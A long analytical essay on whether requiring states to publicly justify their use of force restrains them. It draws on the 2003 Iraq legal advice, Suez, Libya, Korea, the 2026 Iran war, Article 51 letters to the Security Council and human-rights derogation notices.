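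Goldsmith's answer depended on Iraq having committed further breaches. On 14 March his office asked Downing Street to confirm that this was Blair's "unequivocal" view, treating it as a judgment for the prime minister, and Blair's office confirmed it the next day. Goldsmith had written on 7 March that the views of the UN weapons inspectors would be highly significant on this point. The letters do not mention the inspectors' views, and the Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. This was an almost purely unilateral determination, stated in one letter that gave no evidence except a quotation from the resolution.

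On 16 March officials met to draft the public explanation. One of them, Mr Macleod, agreed with a colleague that they were in advocacy mode, and told the Iraq Inquiry that by then they knew Goldsmith's view and only had to present it clearly. The Cabinet received the resulting text the next day, but not the advice of 7 March, which gave arguments on both sides. One minister told the Inquiry that the Cabinet could hardly have questioned the Attorney General's conclusion that the war was lawful. The Inquiry also records that MPs had asked to see the advice. Blair replied on 14 March that legal advice stays confidential, and that the government would explain the legal basis "at the appropriate time".

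Chilcot's committee gave no opinion on whether the war was lawful, which it thought only a properly constituted international court could settle. But Chilcot called the circumstances in which the government decided there was a legal basis "far from satisfactory", according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*. The committee thought Goldsmith should have had to explain in writing how Blair could find Iraq in breach without a majority in the Security Council, and that senior ministers should have examined that finding together and reported to the Cabinet.

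### What each view can claim from Iraq

Those who think justification restrains governments can point to the importance everyone attached to Goldsmith's answer. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, concluded from the inquiry's evidence that none of the main figures would have gone to war if the Attorney General had found it unlawful. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, had written in 2002 that it was "inconceivable" for the government to send troops without a legal justification. If they were right, Goldsmith could have kept Britain out of the invasion by holding to his January view.

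Britain's search for a second resolution also supports this side. Until 27 February Downing Street could not be sure that Goldsmith would accept war without one, so it had a legal reason to seek the Council's agreement. It also had political reasons, since most of the public opposed a war without UN backing. The search shaped Britain's diplomacy in February, but when it failed the war went ahead. Cryer and Simester (2006) report in *Iraq and the Use of Force* that Robin Cook, the minister who soon resigned over the war, warned the Cabinet on 13 March that after trying so hard for agreement it could not pretend that agreement did not matter. By then the government had another legal justification for war.

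Straw had been preparing for this outcome. On 6 February he wrote to Goldsmith that express authorisation would be the safest basis for war, but that he doubted Britain could get it and "something less" might have to do. He also complained that government lawyers were too dogmatic about international law, which he thought almost always allowed several reasonable readings. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, later recalled that the handling of Goldsmith's advice gave her the impression that the government regarded international law "simply as an impediment to be removed". She resigned over the legal case, but Cryer and Simester note that she confirmed her reason only in February 2004, too late to embarrass the government into changing course.

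Iraq is better evidence for the sceptics. Over four months the British plan to use force hardly changed, while the legal advice on a further Security Council resolution went from "necessary" to "preferable" to unnecessary. The record shows no target or date that the government changed because a lawyer objected. But the law did narrow the government's choice of arguments. The inquiry noted "consistent and unambiguous" advice that self-defence would not justify the war, and the government did not rely on that argument.

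No treaty obliged Blair to publish the advice or to explain himself before he acted. The pressure to give reasons came from the armed forces, the civil service, Parliament and the custom of consulting the Attorney General. On either reading, Iraq is therefore a test of what an expectation to give reasons does inside a government, which is only part of what a treaty duty might do.

### Britain and the Korean War

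Most research on international law and the use of force concerns the United States in recent wars. *Unbound in War?* (2020) instead studies Britain in the Korean War, using declassified papers, diaries and memoirs. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Two days later, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, the Security Council recommended that members help the South. Britain sent ships and then troops, although its military chiefs thought Korea unimportant.

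The papers record changes that lawyers or legal arguments helped bring about before decisions were final. The Americans wanted the resolution of 27 June to mention other Communist "encroachments" in Asia. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that it deal strictly with Korea, and the Americans agreed. Washington's draft of the next resolution called the Council's earlier act a "decision" and proposed an enforcement committee. Kenneth Younger, standing in for Bevin, objected that the Council had only made a recommendation, which, unlike a decision, does not bind UN members under the Charter. British diplomats helped steer the Americans away from the committee.

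Britain also kept its ships out of the American blockade of Taiwan. Ministers attributed this to "the special legal position we were in", which the study takes to mean Britain's recognition of the Communist government in Beijing. But they used the phrase while agreeing what to say in public, so it is weaker evidence than legal advice given before the navy received its orders. Britain also had other reasons to stay out, since it traded with China, held Hong Kong and feared a wider war. When officials suggested in July that Britain might have to become involved if China attacked Taiwan, Bevin raised a non-legal objection, that this meant "a general war".

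Legal work on the war itself came later. The Cabinet agreed on 25 July to send a brigade from Britain. On 4 September the Attorney General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, wrote to the Lord Chancellor that "from one point of view it does not much matter what the law is", because Britain had committed itself. He still thought it important to show that Britain's steps rested on law, to rally world opinion. His letter strongly supports the sceptical view that states use law to rationalise decisions they have already made. But he was writing about whether Britain could fight, which ministers had settled, and not about the limits of the operation, on which Bevin and Younger had won changes in June and July.

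Ministers can also hear a legal objection before they decide and still reject it. By 1952 some captured Chinese and North Korean soldiers did not want to go home. The Third Geneva Convention required states to return prisoners without delay after the fighting ended, and a Foreign Office official argued in April that Britain should accept forced return if necessary to get an armistice. Anthony Eden, by then foreign secretary, had thought the legal grounds for refusing were poor, but he could not bear to send men back "to death or worse". Ministers put humanitarian and political reasons ahead of the legal objection, and the government supported the American refusal to force prisoners home.

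*Unbound in War?* concludes that law shaped what Britain did and how it could defend its actions, but that the evidence is mixed on whether leaders acted because they felt legally bound. The first finding matters more for a duty to justify. The changes to the American drafts were restraint in the sense that they changed how a state acted, whatever ministers felt, although they mainly restrained the United States rather than Britain.

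### Whether expecting to explain improves decisions

Keitner argues in *Explaining International Acts* that officials have an incentive to decide more carefully when they expect Parliament, the press, allies or a later inquiry to ask for their reasons, even if no court will review the decision. She quotes Abram Chayes, once the US State Department's chief lawyer, who thought that having to justify an act provides "an important substantive check" on its legality. On this account, a government will not even consider an action that lacks a reasonable legal explanation.

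Kosovo in 1999 offers some support for the view that a duty to justify restrains states. Michael Matheson, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, described broad agreement within NATO that armed action was necessary, and a shared worry that the wrong justification would weaken the limits on force. Because of that worry, the United States announced no legal doctrine. A purely expedient government would have ignored the risk. But Matheson describes officials choosing a reason for a war they agreed was necessary, and nothing in his account suggests that the worry led them to bomb fewer places or stop sooner.

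In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France jointly bombed targets in Syria after alleged chemical attacks on civilians. Britain relied on a doctrine it had set out in a policy paper in August 2013. The paper claimed a right of humanitarian intervention if there was convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme distress, if there was no practicable alternative to force, and if the force was necessary, proportionate and strictly limited in time and scope. France said that the strikes conformed to the "goals and values" of the Charter, and American officials called them justified, legitimate and proportionate without offering a legal doctrine.

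Britain published its test five years before the 2018 strikes, so the test can't be a rationalisation of them in the ordinary sense. Its third condition would have given a British lawyer definite grounds for objecting to a long list of targets. But the United States and France took part in the same limited operation without Britain's test. Britain may have limited the joint plan, or Washington may have wanted a brief strike anyway. The United States had struck a single Syrian airfield on its own in April 2017, without publishing a legal justification, so it is doubtful that the British conditions explain the small scale of the 2018 strikes.

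Iraq is the hardest case for Keitner's argument, and she discusses it at length. Blair's government said it expected to have to explain itself, and it consulted its lawyers repeatedly over four months. But this expectation led it to look for an acceptable answer and to scrutinise that answer less once it had one. Keitner accepts that law both constrains and emboldens leaders, and that lawyers will often try to accommodate what politicians want. Her claim holds up better in a weaker form, in which expecting to explain a decision makes officials seek legal advice, but other conditions determine whether the advice can affect the decision.

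### What brings the legal work forward

The most obvious of these conditions is when the reasons are due. Article 51 requires a state to report measures it has already taken, so a government can comply fully even if its lawyers start work after the strike. If states had to give reasons before acting, or before a waiting period began, they would have to draft them while ministers could still change the plan. A state under attack cannot wait, but states can publish their legal test in advance, as Britain did in 2013. Even then, a government may commit itself before it acts. Boyce demanded a clear legal answer before the invasion, but by then British forces were in the Gulf and Blair had been making the case for months.

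The first reader of the reasons also matters. Goldsmith knew what Downing Street hoped to hear, just as the participants in the experiments knew whether their partner was liberal or conservative. His view moved towards what Downing Street wanted, though slowly and with reasons. The experiments suggest that officials would think harder if they had to satisfy well-informed readers whose opinions they could not predict. A treaty might achieve this by requiring that the members of a reviewing panel be chosen only after the state has submitted its statement.

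A requirement to set out the opposing arguments would have made a difference in March 2003. A duty to state only a legal conclusion lets a government settle its doubts in private and publish a page that omits them, as Blair's did. Goldsmith's advice of 7 March was franker because he could say that a court might disagree. Demands for a yes or no removed that warning, so a duty to declare an act lawful without qualification may push lawyers towards false certainty. On 15 March, Downing Street would have found it harder to state who had assessed the facts, and whether independent inspectors agreed, than to write the letter it sent.

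If states had to publish all their legal advice immediately, lawyers might stop writing down their doubts. Governments give this reason for keeping advice secret, and it is a fair one. A treaty could instead require a state to publish its reasons when it acts and to preserve the underlying advice for release after a fixed period. Lawyers would then write for readers whose views they could not know. But officials might learn to produce files that only look careful, which Tetlock and Mellers describe as "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour put up to deflect awkward questions.

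## Whether a stated reason limits the state or loosens the rule

A published justification is tested when it no longer covers what the government is doing. In the border case, that happens when the rockets have stopped and the army wants to stay. If public reasons restrain states, the government withdraws, because it has given no reason that covers an occupation. Otherwise, the army stays and the government argues that responding to rocket fire has always included preventing more of it. When other governments don't object to that argument, the rule permits more than it did before.

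A stated reason can limit one operation and still make later ones easier to defend. Suppose that, without a duty to explain, ten governments would each have struck twelve sites, 120 in all. With the duty, each strikes only the four sites it can link to an attack, but their published reasons make such strikes more acceptable. If the number of operations then rises from ten to more than thirty, at four sites each, governments strike more sites than they would have without the duty. The history of a single war can show that a government struck fewer sites, but not that operations later became more frequent.

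### Suez, 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Britain and France prepared to take it back by force. On 14 October, according to *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*, a French general, Maurice Challe, brought the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, a plan. Israel would attack Egypt in the Sinai desert, and Britain and France would then occupy the canal zone, ostensibly to separate the combatants and protect the canal. Eden liked the idea. The stated reason was a pretext in the strict sense, because the allies chose it two weeks before the fighting began.

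Israel invaded on 29 October. The next day Britain and France told both armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal. The main Israeli forces had not come near it, so in practice Egypt would have had to retreat inside its own territory. According to HistoryNet, the allies wanted Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to reject the ultimatum. He did, and they began bombing Egypt on 31 October.

The pretext also slowed the invasion. Under the plan, troops would land only after an interval long enough to make the pretext plausible. The first paratroopers did not drop until 5 November, though the pretext explains only part of the delay, since the ships needed several days to sail from Malta anyway. By then the UN General Assembly had called for a ceasefire, and others had begun to use Eden's stated reason against him. He had told the House of Commons that Britain would be glad to let the UN take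 over keeping the peace. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, took up the offer and proposed a UN force.

Egypt was already willing to stop fighting when British ministers heard on 4 November that Israel was ready to accept the ceasefire too. The Cabinet discussed postponing the landings or calling them off. R. A. Butler, a senior minister, later recalled arguing that Britain could not claim to be separating armies that had already stopped fighting. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, wrote in his diary of the campaign that the allies asked Israel to hold back its acceptance. Once it seemed that Israel had not accepted unconditionally, most British ministers chose to go ahead. The stated aim of stopping the war mattered enough for the allies to want the fighting to last a little longer, but it did not prevent the landings.

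The main force landed on 6 November and stopped at midnight. Alistair Lexden (2016) writes that British troops secured half the canal in 24 hours and would have needed only 48 to complete the mission. By the time they stopped, Israel and Egypt had both accepted the ceasefire. Eden wrote in his memoirs that this had removed the occasion for intervening. Going by the dates alone, Suez is good evidence that a stated reason can restrain a state, because the operation ended when its stated reason did.

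But Eden was also facing Soviet threats and trouble with sterling. The Imperial War Museums recount that Britain faced having to devalue its currency and that President Eisenhower, appalled that the operation had begun without his knowledge, pressed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to refuse Britain any help. France allows a rough comparison, since it had given the same reason and faced the same ceasefire, but it was less exposed to American financial pressure because it had arranged IMF credit in October, before the invasion. The French strongly opposed stopping. They also had their own quarrel with Nasser over Algeria, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that financial pressure did more than the stated reason to halt the British.

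The stated reason had more influence on how Britain left. Eden could present the halt as a success for the policy he had announced, and a UN force was on its way to take over. Once it arrived, Britain had no public reason to stay, and its troops had gone before Christmas. The National Army Museum describes the original plan as one to occupy the canal "in the guise of peacemakers", and that guise let opponents offer Britain a way to withdraw. It also harmed Eden. On 20 December he told the Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack, which was untrue, and he resigned the following month, citing his health.

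### Libya, 2011

The states that intervened in Libya had a reason that the Security Council had approved in advance. An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in February 2011, and by mid-March his forces were close to rebel-held Benghazi. On 17 March, in Resolution 1973, the Council authorised states to take all necessary measures to protect civilians under threat of attack. It ruled out a foreign occupation force and required states to report the measures they took. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, counts Libya among the few interventions to protect people that had the Council's authority.

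In a joint newspaper article in April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy accepted that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but wrote that NATO had to continue its operations while he was in power so that civilians would remain protected. A few days earlier, Gaddafi had accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, which the rebels rejected because it left him in place. His forces were still shelling the town of Misrata, so NATO had grounds to doubt his word. It kept bombing until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October, and ended its mission on 31 October. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

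The mandate failed to prevent this because of how it defined the end of the task. At Suez, anyone could see whether two armies had stopped fighting. In Libya, the operation could end when civilians were no longer under threat, and the governments bombing Gaddafi judged this by predicting what he would do. The Council had decided that force was justified, but those governments in effect decided on their own whether it still was. Any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed ending the mandate earlier, and three of them were taking part in the campaign.

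Libya also counts against Goodman's theory that humanitarian reasons make governments readier to settle. After describing Gaddafi as a ruler who would massacre his people, the three leaders could hardly accept an agreement that kept him in office. The ban on occupation held in the sense that NATO sent no army, but after Iraq none of these governments wanted to send one, so the ban may not have restrained them.

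In response, other states became less willing to give such permission. Russia and China had abstained on Resolution 1973, but in October 2011 they vetoed a resolution on Syria. The Russian ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia was an ally of the Syrian government and might have vetoed the resolution anyway. Still, stretched justifications may not steadily widen a rule, because other states can respond by guarding it more closely.

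### Justifications that reshape the law

The Libya intervention lasted seven months, but a rule may take decades to loosen. *When intelligence accountability backfires* (Duroy, 2026) covers a longer period. During the Cold War, governments mostly said nothing about what their intelligence services did. After 2001, leaks and court cases exposed drone strikes, torture and mass surveillance, and campaigners hoped this would make the services obey the law. Duroy argues that liberal democracies instead defended the practices as lawful, and that these defences changed the law without any change to the treaties.

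Duroy looks for change in three properties of a rule: whether states regard it as binding, how clear it is, and whether outsiders such as courts have authority to interpret it. Her fullest case is surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that Western agencies were collecting communications data in bulk. Governments argued for years, at the UN and in European courts, that this was compatible with the right to privacy. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that bulk interception is not unlawful in principle. It set an eight-part test of the rules and safeguards around interception, but left governments wide discretion to decide whether they need it. Duroy concludes that a state can now follow the letter of privacy law while defeating its purpose.

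American officials claimed that human rights law did not apply to their drone strikes, and most states and courts rejected this. The officials also claimed a right of self-defence against armed groups in countries that were unable or unwilling to stop them. Some governments endorsed parts of this second argument, others disputed it, and no court settled it. Duroy thinks this long dispute has made it less clear what Article 51 of the UN Charter allows, which helps the next government that wants to stretch it.

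In her account, silence can also weaken the rule. When an American drone killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022, President Biden announced the strike without claiming that international law permitted it. Other governments, apart from the Taliban, praised the killing or said nothing. She argues that if governments explain some strikes and not others, and nobody objects, the rule begins to look optional.

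If both speaking and staying silent can weaken a rule, the effect must depend on how others respond, and Duroy accepts this. The claims about human rights law had no effect on the rules' clarity, because states and courts firmly rejected them. She treats a strong reaction from other states or courts as protection against the whole weakening process. She is therefore warning about unanswered reasons more than arguing against giving reasons.

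A harder problem is that, by Duroy's own account, nobody enforced the existing legal rules against intelligence agencies during the Cold War. If so, the law had little constraining power to lose. A court that permits bulk interception under eight conditions has allowed more than a strict reading of the right to privacy would, but in the 1970s no agency had to meet any conditions. The European court also found that the British and Swedish systems, as they stood, failed the test that she regards as an invitation to evasion, and so violated the right to private life.

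She also does not measure what agencies gave up. She grants that having to justify an activity later rules out some options, because no lawyer could defend them in public. These discarded options leave as little trace as the cancelled military operations discussed earlier. Her thesis would be in doubt if researchers found many of them, or if they found that agencies whose governments never had to defend themselves in court were no more intrusive than the others. She limits her conclusions to intelligence, where courts defer to governments and other states seldom complain, whereas an invaded state does.

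One of her findings even supports a duty to publish reasons early. American lawyers developed their theories about drones and interrogation in secret memoranda. By the time the public saw these theories, the government had relied on them for years and would not give them up, because they covered so much past conduct. Objections might have had more effect if officials had published the arguments when they first used them.

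### What rivals do with a justification

When a government stretches a rule, states it distrusts can use the stretched version too. Combe (2024), in *The Russian Reversal*, compares Russia's case for invading Ukraine in 2022 with American arguments for six uses of force between 1983 and 2020. Combe, a US Marine Corps lawyer writing in a personal capacity, finds American parallels for most of what Moscow said about Ukraine.

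| Russian claim about Ukraine | American parallel | Difference that Combe sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine sought biological weapons or a "dirty bomb" | Iraq's alleged weapons, 2003 | Iraq had used chemical weapons before, while the Russian claim has no factual basis |
| Ukraine was committing genocide against Russians | The rescue of Americans in Grenada, 1983, and the Kosovo war, 1999 | Russia produced the crisis by supporting separatists and handing out passports |
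| Two breakaway regions needed collective defence | The request for help from Grenada's governor-general | The regions are not states and had no right to secede |

Combe concludes that the Russian claims share the weaknesses of the American ones, and that the difference between them, though it matters, is one "of degree, rather than kind". Regime change is an awkward case for him, because he argues that the scale of Russia's invasion shows its real aim but concedes that the American occupation of Iraq failed Washington's own standard for limited self-defence.

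Combe leaves open whether Russia copied the United States or whether two powerful states with similar incentives arrived at similar arguments. Even if Russia did copy, the resemblance does not show that it would have stayed out of Ukraine without Kosovo to cite. Russia had wanted control over Ukraine for its own reasons, and Combe doubts that better American conduct would have deterred it. An effect on third countries is more plausible. Combe says that a casual observer would not readily see the difference between Kosovo and the breakaway regions, so an American diplomat has a harder job explaining it.

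This reuse can support either view. Sceptics can say that once one state claims an exception, every state can use it, as Hurd argues about self-defence. But a government that expects its rivals to quote it has a reason to claim less, as American lawyers said they were doing over Kosovo. Reuse can also discredit an argument. Combe notes that Russia's talk of genocide produced a backlash against humanitarian intervention, and scholars called for renewed respect for sovereignty. The borrowed justification therefore became harder for everyone to use.

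### The stated grounds for the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. D'Alessandra sorts the US administration's explanations into three groups: protecting Iranian protesters from their government, changing that government, and self-defence against a range of threats. The administration claims only self-defence in its official legal texts, so the law did limit what American lawyers wrote, but there is much less evidence that it limited what the armed forces did.

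The grounds within self-defence also kept changing. After bombing three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the Security Council in a letter that it had acted in collective self-defence (*Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2025). On the first day of the new war, Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Council that Iran's missiles and nuclear ambitions posed a "grave and mounting danger" (Arab News, *US vows to stand by allies, defends strikes on Iran*, 2026).

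Ten days later he sent the letter that Article 51 requires, which the UN Security Council published as *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). The two-page letter gives several purposes: protecting American forces, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, protecting allies in the region and defending Israel. It cites Iran's missile production and nuclear programme, attacks by Iran's allies and the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It also says that the war is the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way. It does not identify a particular attack that set off the operation or an event that would end it.

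The longest official explanation came on 21 April, after a ceasefire had begun. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued mainly that the United States had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. He wrote that the United States did not rely on the claim that an Iranian attack was imminent, and that a state in a continuing conflict need not show again that force is necessary each time it acts. He added that sending the Council a new letter in March had no legal bearing on whether a new conflict had begun. On that view, a government can report a use of force without conceding that there is anything new to justify. ThePrint notes that the department posted the statement on its website but, unusually, did not send it to the media.

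The argument works only if the conflict continued between the two rounds of fighting, and according to the statement, no party had declared it over. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* points out that President Trump had announced the war's "Official END" in June 2025, and that in October the State Department had listed Iran and Israel among the wars he had ended. The argument also fits poorly with an earlier American position. Combe observes that when the Justice Department defended the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, it could have claimed that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, but did not. He suspects that officials wanted to avoid escalation. The reason given in 2026 is broader than the one they used to defend that single strike, and could cover any number of strikes.

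The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a US president to end military operations after sixty days unless Congress authorises them. On 1 May, ten days after Rubinstein's statement, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities which began on 28 February "have terminated", as quoted in Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). His evidence was a ceasefire that had lasted since 7 April. The government thus treated a pause of less than four weeks as the end of hostilities when it faced a deadline, although it had maintained that a pause of more than eight months did not end the conflict with Iran when it was explaining why it could attack. A group of senators disputed the notice and asked for the legal opinion behind it in a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine. On 7 May the United States struck two places on the Iranian coast, and an official said that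 this did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

A government lawyer could answer that "hostilities" in an American statute and "armed conflict" in international law are different terms with different tests. That is true, though Rubinstein's statement used a test for when hostilities end. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) also defends the strikes, rejecting the conclusion, common among international lawyers, that nothing in the law could justify them. The government may have a sound legal case for the war that it presented badly. But the effect of a duty to explain depends on what the government says, and by May its statements were hard to reconcile.

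The number of grounds a state can give is a serious problem for the view that reasons restrain. Britain gave a single reason at Suez, which expired when the armies stopped. With four purposes and a conflict going back decades, no event removes them all. In the threshold model, observers had a 0.6 chance of exposing a bad justification when the government stated one ground, and the expected loss was 18. Suppose a government offers three grounds, each with an independent 0.6 chance of collapsing, and is penalised only if all three collapse. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, and the expected loss falls to 6.5. Without any duty to explain, the expected loss was 6, so two extra reasons remove almost all of the duty's effect.

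The figure overstates the benefit, because several grounds can contradict one another. Just Security could use the government's announcements against it only because the government had made them. But exposing a contradiction hurts a state only if somebody acts on it, and by the end of March the war's critics in Congress had narrowly lost every vote to stop it. The sixty-day limit did more than the letters to the Security Council, since it at least forced the president to take a position on a fixed date. The limit did not produce the ceasefire, which came more than three weeks before that date.

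The view that justifications loosen rules also becomes harder to apply, because a government that abandons each reason after a few weeks gives other states little consistent practice to follow. If Duroy is right, what happens to the rule depends on whether governments reject the American claims or leave them unanswered. The most dangerous one to leave unanswered is the claim about a continuing conflict, because it would free a state from having to show a new attack. Just Security compares this with Russia and Ukraine, which had been in an armed conflict since 2014, though nobody would accept that this made the invasion of 2022 lawful. A government that accepts the American argument about Iran would have trouble explaining why the same argument does not justify that invasion.

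## What reason-giving duties in treaties have done

When the United States explained its war on Iran to the Security Council, the Council had no obligation to answer. Sceptics expect reasons to have little effect in such cases. People who think that justification restrains states expect reasons to have more effect when a court or panel can reject them. Both sides therefore predict that review matters. Treaties allow a partial test of this prediction, because some require reasons that nobody examines and others require reasons that judges eventually review.

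| Provision | What the state must supply | When | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 51 | A report of measures taken in self-defence | Immediately | The Security Council, which seldom considers the reports |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 4 | The rights it is suspending, and why | Immediately | The UN Human Rights Committee, if a complaint or periodic report reaches it |
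| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | The extraordinary events behind its withdrawal | Three months before leaving | Nobody has the task |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV | The extraordinary events behind its withdrawal | Six months before leaving | Nobody has the task |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines, Article 20 | A full explanation of its reasons | Six months before leaving | Nobody has the task |
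| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, Article XXI | Nothing in the text, but panels expect it to name the security interest | When another member sues | A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| French-Djiboutian convention of 1986, Article 17 | Its reasons for refusing legal help | When it refuses | The ICJ, if both states accept its jurisdiction |

### Letters to the Security Council

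The Harvard catalogue of Article 51 letters is the annex to *Quantum of Silence* (2019), by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum. Researchers can search it by date, sender and the party the sender blamed for the threat, but finding out what a letter led to is much harder. Lewis and colleagues conclude that governments do not publicly respond to most of the legal positions other states take on the use of force.

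States report self-defence to the UN Security Council more often than they used to. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, found more reports since 2001 than in the previous 55 years. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). These totals cannot show whether more governments now comply with the duty to report or more of them use force.

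States still often use force without reporting it. Only 11 of the 75 partners in the American-led coalition against Islamic State had sent letters citing Article 51, though this is not a compliance rate, because many partners contributed money or training and did no fighting. Israel is a clearer case. Its outgoing army chief said in January 2019 that it had hit Iranian and allied targets in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility, yet Sievers and Daws found no Israeli report between 2006 and August 2019. They mention no penalty for the failure to report.

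India has also avoided formally claiming self-defence. In February 2019 its aircraft struck what it called a militant training base at Balakot in Pakistan, after a suicide bombing had killed more than 40 Indian police. The foreign secretary described the strike as a "non-military pre-emptive action" and did not invoke Article 51. India also sent no letter to the Security Council after its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, although its officials used the language of self-defence in public. Posner and Goldsmith's pooling argument implies that the omission should have looked suspicious, but India seems to have suffered little for it. India's careful wording is also hard to reconcile with the idea that states lose nothing by making legal claims, since a government that believed this could have sent the usual letter. Sievers and Daws think the motive was probably political.

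States that report their use of force to the UN Security Council under Article 51 decide for themselves how much to commit to. On 8 January 2020 the Council received letters from both the United States and Iran. The United States reported measures that "include" the strike that killed Qasem Soleimani, according to Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations* (2020), and that wording left room for more strikes. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020) quotes Iran's letter, which said that Iran "took and concluded" a proportionate response against an American air base. With this wording, Iran told Washington that the exchange could end there. The letter looks more like an announcement than a restraint, since Iran had presumably settled the size of its strike before anyone drafted it.

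Russia's letter of 24 February 2022 shows how little the duty requires. Russia told the Council that it was acting under Article 51 and attached the speech Vladimir Putin had given that morning. This satisfied the text of the duty on the first day of the invasion. The speech made the claims about genocide and the breakaway regions that Combe examines, and contained nothing an outsider could check.

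Putin's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide nevertheless allowed Ukraine to take Russia to court. Ukraine could not sue over the invasion as such, but both states belong to the Genocide Convention, which lets the ICJ settle disputes about genocide. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine asked the court to rule that the claim was false. In March 2022 the judges ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations, and Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 they decided that the Convention did not let them rule on whether Russia had broken it by invading on a false pretext. That left only Ukraine's request for a finding that it had not committed genocide. The case embarrassed Russia somewhat and showed other governments that a vaguer letter would have been safer.

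The Security Council rarely responds to Article 51 letters. Just Security notes that a letter does not trigger a meeting, though members' legal advisers usually discuss it informally. A Mexican diplomat said that his government did not know whether the Council does anything with the letters "beyond acting as a filing office". Syria complained in February 2018 that the Council's failure to stop the American-led coalition from relying on Article 51 had let Turkey use the same argument for its attack. Syria had an interest in saying so, but Turkey had cited the article twelve days earlier.

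The Security Council can reject a claim when its permanent members agree. In 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor but imposed no sanctions. The United States argued that the capacity to injure another state was not enough to justify force. Hakimi (2018), in *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, argues that states with a weak legal case sometimes ask the Council for support short of authorisation, such as a press release, and that this support makes the operation harder to challenge legally. If she is right, states value the Council's statements more than their own letters to it.

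Allies can also penalise a state that uses force. Spain and, at least at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States over the 2026 war on Iran because they thought it illegal, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who had helped draft such letters. In the threshold model, *L* was not zero. But these governments were judging the war, and nothing suggests that a better letter would have changed their view or that having to write one delayed the attack.

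In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice counted the United States' failure to report its actions to the Security Council against its claim of self-defence. In the early 1980s the United States had armed the Contra rebels and mined Nicaraguan harbours, claiming to defend El Salvador and its neighbours. It had itself used a missing report as an argument against the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. But the American claim failed mainly because the judges found that Nicaragua had not committed an armed attack.

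The judgment did not change American policy much. The United States had stopped taking part in the case in 1985 and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction later that year. It vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and paid nothing. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991. The ruling gave every other state a reason to send letters to the Council, because a brief letter removes the risk that judges will treat silence as an admission. Even that effect is uncertain, since the United States had already reported its bombing of Libya to the Council two months before the judgment.

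There is some evidence that the law on force restrains leaders. *In the Court of World Opinion* (Appel 2012) examines international crises from 1946 to 2005 and finds that leaders were less likely to escalate to large-scale force when the law forbade it than when they had a right of self-defence. It also finds that international organisations gave more support to the side with that right. But a state with a right of self-defence has usually just been attacked, which gives it reasons to fight apart from the law. More importantly, Article 51 required UN members to report acts of self-defence throughout the period, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having to explain oneself from the effect of the rule.

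### Notices that a state is suspending rights

Human rights treaties allow a state to *derogate*, or suspend certain rights, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It may never suspend others, including the right not to be tortured. The drafters feared that crises would give governments an excuse to dismantle democracy, and they expected international notice and monitoring to limit the damage.

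*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) tested which states file these notices. It recorded the notices sent under the UN covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Coders then searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for emergencies, declared or not. Between 1977 and 2007 they found 1,193 country-years in which a state bound by at least one of the treaties had an emergency. A notice was in force in only about a fifth of them. Some of the other governments may not have needed to suspend any rights, but many broke the treaty without giving notice.

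Stable democracies filed notices more often, and so did countries whose courts could rule on the government's acts. Hafner-Burton and colleagues controlled for political violence, population, income and the time since the last notice. Their full model implies that stable democracy multiplied the odds of filing by about 2.5 and such a court by about 2. A country with a 10 per cent chance of filing would have about a 22 per cent chance if it were a stable democracy, and about 36 per cent if it also had such a court. Trade with the United States or the European Union, and aid from them, made no detectable difference.

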